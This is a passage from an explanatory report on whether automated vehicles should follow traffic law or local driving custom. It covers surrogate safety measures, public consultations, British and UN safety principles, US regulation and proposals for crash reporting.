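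Hard braking is a useful substitute for crashes only if less of it means fewer crashes. Li and colleagues cite two conditions from earlier research: the substitute events should have similar causes to crashes, and the two should rise and fall together. They found a statistically significant link in both Virginia and California, after allowing for differences such as road type and ramps. The coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a road with twice the rate of hard braking would have about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

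A developer that halved its cars' hard braking therefore couldn't say how many crashes it had prevented. Crashes would fall by about 15% using the Virginia figure and about 1% using the California one. Both estimates assume that reducing hard braking would itself reduce crashes, but the road layout may cause both. Li and colleagues describe a stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area where drivers joining and leaving have to cross paths within about 100 metres. Its rate of hard braking is more than 70 times the average for California freeways, and it had over 80 crashes in ten years. Norm-following cars might brake less hard there, but they would still have to merge in the same short distance.

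The study also compares roads rather than ways of driving. Its hard-braking data come from September 2025 and its crash data from the previous decade, so it can detect lasting features of a road but not the effect of new software.

Hard braking may predict rear-end crashes better than crashes in general. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study by Hunter and colleagues that compared hard braking with four and a half years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. Junctions with more hard braking tended to have more of these crashes, and the link was strong for braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line. Eight junctions is a small sample, but hard braking and rear-end crashes both plausibly happen because a driver notices too late that the traffic ahead is stopping.

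When researchers use hard braking to evaluate etiquette, it matters whose braking they count. A robotaxi programmed to yield early and gently will brake hard less often by design, whether or not crashes decrease. If it brakes hard for a child and prevents a collision, that still counts against it. To test whether other drivers misread the robotaxi, researchers would do better to count how often the driver behind it brakes hard, which its rear sensors can record.

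### Near misses

A near miss is closer to a crash than hard braking is, because two road users almost reach the same place at the same time. Researchers can use near misses to estimate how many collisions to expect. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 encounters in which a car and a pedestrian miss each other by less than 1 second, and 100 in which they miss by less than half a second. If the number keeps falling tenfold with every half-second, about 10 encounters would have a gap of zero, which is a collision.

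That estimate depends on the pattern continuing down to zero, and learned norms could change the pattern. People who know what a car will do may be comfortable passing closer to it. A car that piggybacks at a four-way stop also accepts small gaps on purpose, because it has good reason to expect the others to wait, so it could have more near misses than a timid car without having more collisions. A car that always left large gaps would have few near misses of its own but might still confuse the driver behind.

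Near misses in which someone visibly changes their mind are probably the best substitute measure for collisions caused by misread signals. If a pedestrian steps out and jumps back, or a driver starts to turn and then brakes, one side probably expected the other to do something else. These events should be much more common than crashes, and a car's cameras can record them. To estimate collisions from them, a company would have to measure how many occur for each crash, with a separate measurement for the norm-following version because its ratio might be different.

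## Which norms to require, and who decides

On a freeway with a 65 mph limit, most drivers are doing 75. An automated car that joins them can obey the limit or keep up. If it obeys the limit and 1,000 cars an hour use its lane, a driver will catch up with it about every 27 seconds and have to slow down or change lanes. But 65 mph is better in an emergency, because a car that brakes hard from that speed stops in about 60 metres, while one that brakes equally hard from 75 is still doing 37 mph at that point. A similar conflict arises on quiet streets where local drivers roll through stop signs.

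Regulators can require automated vehicles to obey the law strictly, let them follow local custom, or require them to obey the law except in specified cases. Nobody has run a trial to show which option leads to fewer collisions, but regulators still have to choose.

### Law, custom and exceptions

Strict obedience has the advantage that anyone can look up the rules. Legislators who answer to voters wrote them, and a regulator can test whether a car follows them. Strict obedience also stops a fleet of thousands of cars from making a bad habit more common.

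The case for following custom is strongest where other people's safety depends on predicting what the car will do. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may look left for traffic, keep moving and hit it when it stops. But some people do stop fully at stop signs, so the driver behind has to be ready for that anyway. Breaking the law also doesn't always make a car easier to predict. A car that holds a steady 65 mph is predictable even to a driver who wants it to go faster, so speeding would mostly save time.

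Named exceptions suit situations in which strict obedience would leave a car stuck or put someone in danger. The British rule that lets drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle is one. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform, asked the public about more controversial ones: whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. The answers were very mixed, according to Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021), in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*

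It also matters who writes the exceptions. Tesla's rolling-stop function had precise conditions, but Tesla chose them itself, and it disabled the function after meeting with the regulator.

Much of the etiquette that could prevent misread signals doesn't conflict with the law. Traffic law rarely specifies how early a car should brake for a pedestrian, how far back it should stop or how quickly it should take its turn. A regulator can ask for familiar behaviour in all these cases and still require the car to keep to the speed limit and stop at stop signs.

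### What people predict and what they think right

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) proposes Drivership, a framework for judging such choices. Four of the seven main authors worked at Waymo, so the company helped to write a standard that could be used to judge its own cars. The other three were at universities, and one of them, Melissa Cefkin, had earlier co-written the account of Nissan's fieldwork on piggybacking.

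The framework distinguishes three kinds of expectation. The table applies them to a minor collision on a freeway, an example from the paper.

| Expectation | Meaning | After a minor freeway collision |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | What people believe others will do | The other driver leaves |
| Normative | What people believe others ought to do | Both drivers pull onto the shoulder |
| Furtherance | What could be done to improve the road system | Both leave at the next exit and stop there, away from fast traffic |

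Drivership means meeting a society's shared normative expectations, as far as physics and technology allow. People expect many drivers to speed, but they think drivers should keep to a safe speed, based on the posted limit. A car that follows the framework would therefore drive at about 65 mph on the freeway. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that speed-related crashes killed about 12,000 people in the US in 2022. They also put safety above courtesy, so good driving can be discourteous but not unsafe.

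An automated car still needs empirical expectations to predict other people. When it turns across traffic, it should allow for an oncoming driver going well over the speed limit, while keeping its own speed legal. If its planner didn't distinguish what drivers do from what they should do, the car might speed because others do, or turn in front of a speeding car because that car should be going slower.

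Fraade-Blanar and colleagues acknowledge that the framework helps less when people disagree about what is right. They also accept that normative expectations have no single source, and list regulations, training materials for new drivers and interviews among the possible sources. The choice of source can determine which behavior counts as right. A company that interviewed its passengers might conclude that its cars should pull away quickly behind pedestrians, while one that interviewed pedestrians might conclude the opposite.

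For breaches of traffic law, the paper suggests combining tests of a car's abilities with monitoring on the road to check that specified events occur at "acceptably low rates". This is more realistic than demanding a perfect record, since a car sometimes has to break a rule to avoid a crash or obey a police officer. But if the company sets those rates privately, outsiders can't judge whether they are low enough. The paper is also conceptual and doesn't test whether cars that meet normative expectations collide less.

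### What the public expects

In 2018, Ricci and colleagues at the University of the West of England in Bristol held eight focus groups in which 65 people discussed pictures from the Highway Code. Participants generally expected automated vehicles to follow the Code, including in 20 mph zones. Cyclists liked the idea most. One cyclist, looking at the Code's picture of a car giving a cyclist plenty of room, said, "I wish I did get overtaken like that."

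But some also worried that a law-abiding car would never get anywhere. One participant said traffic flow depends on people taking chances, and imagined the car waiting two days to edge out of a junction. Another asked how it would handle "consensual breaking of the rules", such as when a pedestrian with priority catches a driver's eye and lets the car go first. A driver admitted they would probably become quite aggressive towards automated cars, knowing that the cars would stop and nobody would be there to yell.

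The participants were better educated than the British public and more often middle-aged and white, so their answers can't show how common each view is. They also spoke before most people had seen a driverless car.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) is more recent, but it isn't a representative survey either. Researchers held six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. In Norfolk, non-drivers wanted automated cars to follow the Highway Code very closely, except to avoid an accident. Drivers there wanted the cars to cross road markings when necessary, understand headlight flashes and avoid frustrating others with too much caution. Drivers in Leicester valued politeness, but not so much that it confused people.

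The difference in Norfolk makes sense, because drivers get most of the time savings from flexible driving and people on foot bear more of the danger. But with only 11 non-drivers and 15 drivers, the difference could easily be due to who happened to attend.

Participants agreed more about who should decide. They wanted government to set the standard and were reluctant to let developers assess themselves. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes.

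### Britain's draft principles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles are meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until they do. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House votes against them. As of August 2026, this section of the Act was not yet in force.

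The government published ten draft principles in June 2026, in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). It plans to put the principles to Parliament in 2027, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

Several of the principles concern etiquette. Vehicles should behave predictably, which includes "behaving in a way other road users understand" and communicating their intentions clearly. They should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk, and respond safely to instructions from emergency services. They should also follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including speed limits.

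The draft doesn't rank these principles, so it leaves open what a car should do when obeying the Code makes the car harder to predict. The Act does allow some leeway, because a vehicle counts as travelling legally if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

Under one principle, any data from human drivers used to judge whether a vehicle drives safely should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". At the London side roads described earlier, a benchmark based on all drivers would accept a car that usually failed to give way to waiting pedestrians, while one based on rule-following drivers would require it to give way nearly every time. The wording clearly covers data used to assess a vehicle, but it is less clear whether it also covers the recordings from which a planner learns.

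In workshops and written responses, people mostly described careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours. The government therefore based its principles on behaviour, and believes that vehicles that behave this way will improve road safety. The experiments on norm-following have not yet established that link. The consultation paper cites Waymo's low crash rates, but those also reflect the absence of distracted and drunk driving.

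The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one, partly because the first British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it.

Public support for the "careful and competent" standard for automated vehicles depends on how officials explain it. The share of workshop participants who thought it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The Department for Transport found that people accepted the standard once they understood it to mean better than the average driver.

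### The UN regulation

The UN regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, uses nearly the same standard. As quoted in the British consultation paper, it requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation's purpose as preventing fragmented national approaches.

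The regulation still leaves manufacturers a good deal of freedom. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver and allow for national differences. The guidance includes no presumption that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore win approval with different views of how a careful driver treats someone standing at the kerb. Other draft guidance, from May 2026, covers unreasonable disruption of traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This could apply to a car that waits at a junction long after its turn has come.

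The regulation adopted in June will probably take effect in early 2027, the date given in the British paper. The United Nations (2026) sent countries its formal notice on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Connected Automated Driving had expected the regulation to take effect about a month after adoption. The US endorsed it but isn't a party to the agreement that gives it legal force, so the regulation doesn't bind companies operating there.

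Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the first UN global regulations on automated driving systems but called them the beginning of an evolving framework (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

### Federal and Californian rules

US federal standards cover how a car is built, including its brakes and lights, while the states write traffic law. No federal performance standard yet sets out how an automated car should treat other road users. In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Later that month, the agency said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026).

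In the meantime, NHTSA can influence behaviour through recalls. When Tesla disabled its rolling-stop function in a recall, the federal regulator was in effect enforcing state stop-sign laws. But recalls address faults already on the road, and they don't set a standard in advance for how courteous or assertive a company's cars should be.

California's 2022 rules, as Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote them, required manufacturers to certify that their cars were designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people inside or other road users. That exception would cover swerving over a line to avoid a cyclist, but not piggybacking at a four-way stop, which mainly saves time.

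When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, there was no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a 2024 law has allowed California police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's DMV, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

These notices encourage strict obedience to traffic law more than good etiquette. An officer can report a car that goes out of turn, but has little to report if a car waits so long that two other drivers give up waiting for it and start at the same moment. A regulator that relied only on notices would therefore miss many cases where a car confuses other drivers without breaking the law.

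### Testing behaviour before approval

Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework used to examine learner drivers for automated vehicles, and intend to use it first in commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Tests like these could let a regulator reject a car that hesitates too long or creeps towards people, without waiting for it to hit someone.

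Tests with human participants become expensive if the regulator wants proof that a fault is rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a car confuses people in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters requires about 3,000 encounters in a row in which nobody is confused. At one encounter a minute, that takes 50 hours for a single situation, and the participants would soon learn what the car does. Simulation is far cheaper, but a simulated pedestrian gets confused only if the simulator includes that possibility.

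A regulator could instead compare the car with a computer model of a good driver. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping includes two such models. In research that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite, one model generally responded to hazards later than human drivers did, and the other responded earlier. If experts can't agree on when a careful driver brakes for an obvious hazard, they will find it harder to agree on how long that driver should wait at a junction.

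When the British government asked for evidence in 2025, some respondents thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for a machine. Industry respondents said that nobody could measure a higher standard and that it would depart from international rules. One respondent warned that if a higher standard made the cars too cautious, human drivers might become more aggressive.

Tsipursky argues for testing exceptional situations as well, such as a police officer who waves traffic through against the usual signal. Manufacturers would have to show what the car does, what happens when its confidence drops, and how someone with authority can override it. Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals suggests that the test should also cover an officer hidden by a lorry.

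### A highway code for software

A machine-readable highway code would give every developer the same rules in a form that software can check. But the existing Code is meant for human drivers. For example, it prohibits driving "without reasonable consideration for other road users", which has no obvious numerical equivalent. It also mixes legal duties, marked MUST, with advice, marked SHOULD, which a court may take into account.

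Even an apparently clear rule needs interpretation. Drivers turning into a side road should give way to people waiting to cross it, but Ricci and colleagues ask whether someone who is walking towards the road and clearly means to cross counts as waiting. If the software counts people as waiting only once they have stood within a metre of the kerb for half a second, the car will give way to someone checking their phone on the corner but not to a jogger who is about to run across.

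Each company now makes these choices privately. A public code would let pedestrians' groups and others challenge them. But somebody would have to maintain it, and nuTonomy estimated about 200 rules for one state or city. A mistake in the code would also affect every fleet at once. Companies whose cars use a single network from sensors to steering would probably object most, because they may have no separate set of rules to replace. They could still use the code to check how their cars drive.

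### Shared conventions between manufacturers

Companies could also agree on what a few common movements mean. Suppose one fleet creeps forward at junctions only when it is about to go, and then goes 95% of the time. Another also creeps to get a better view, and then goes only 45% of the time. If people see the two fleets creep equally often and can't tell them apart, a creeping car will go 70% of the time, which makes creeping a less reliable signal than it would be with the first fleet alone.

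A common convention could be that a vehicle moves firmly forward only when it is about to go. The second company would then have to find another way to see round corners, perhaps by moving its sensors closer to the front bumper. Regulators and manufacturers can try to agree on an explicit signal, as they have with standards for marker lamps, but movement is harder to standardise because it depends so much on the street.

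One of the Bristol participants expected "standardised, national rules", and another asked whether each manufacturer would be free to decide. The draft UN guidance largely leaves the decision to manufacturers. A company that has spent years refining its driving style may object to adopting a rival's, and regulators may reasonably worry about setting a convention before anyone knows which works best. A shared convention makes most sense for movements people already understand, such as braking early to yield.

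### What local authorities could decide

Etiquette varies between places, but national or state governments make most of the decisions. The British government treats the safety principles as a matter for Westminster, including in Scotland and Wales. The Act requires it to consult organisations that represent industry, road users and road safety, but not local authorities, although they can respond to the public consultation. In California, local officials can keep automated vehicles out of an emergency area, but the state issues the permits.

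Local authorities often know things a national regulator doesn't. A council may know that crowds leave a stadium through one narrow street, or that drivers on a single-track lane expect the car nearer the passing place to reverse. Participants in the Norfolk workshops wanted automated vehicles to handle such lanes, as well as horses and farm machinery.

If every authority could write its own etiquette, though, manufacturers would have good reason to object. Ten local rules in each of the 15 US cities where Waymo operated in October would give it 150 rules to program and test, and a car might have to switch to different rules partway through a trip. Under a less burdensome arrangement, authorities could identify places where people often misunderstand each other and require the company to show how its cars behave there, without having to write rules.

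### Crash reports that record misread signals

The cheapest of these reforms is probably to add questions about misread signals to the federal crash report, which has no field for them. A useful form would ask four:

- What did the automated vehicle's software predict that the other person would do?
- What had the vehicle just signalled, by its movement or with a display?
- Did the other person see that signal?
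- What did they expect the vehicle to do?

If a driver rear-ends a robotaxi that rolled forward and stopped again, the last two answers would show whether the driver misread its movement or never saw it. Better etiquette would probably help only if the driver misread the movement.

The company already has the data for the first two answers, but the other two require an interview. If an investigator spent two hours on each of 1,000 crashes a year, that would take 2,000 hours, or about one full-time job. Reliably identifying these crashes could make the field trial described earlier less than a tenth as long.

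Companies may object that their software's predictions are trade secrets, or that an admission of a misleading signal could be used against them in court. The other driver also has a reason to blame the robotaxi, especially after hitting it from behind. An independent investigator who doesn't assign legal blame could reduce both problems. Britain's Act provides for independent investigation of incidents involving automated vehicles.

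Police would need to ask similar questions after a sample of crashes between human drivers. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether people misread automated cars more often than they misread each other.
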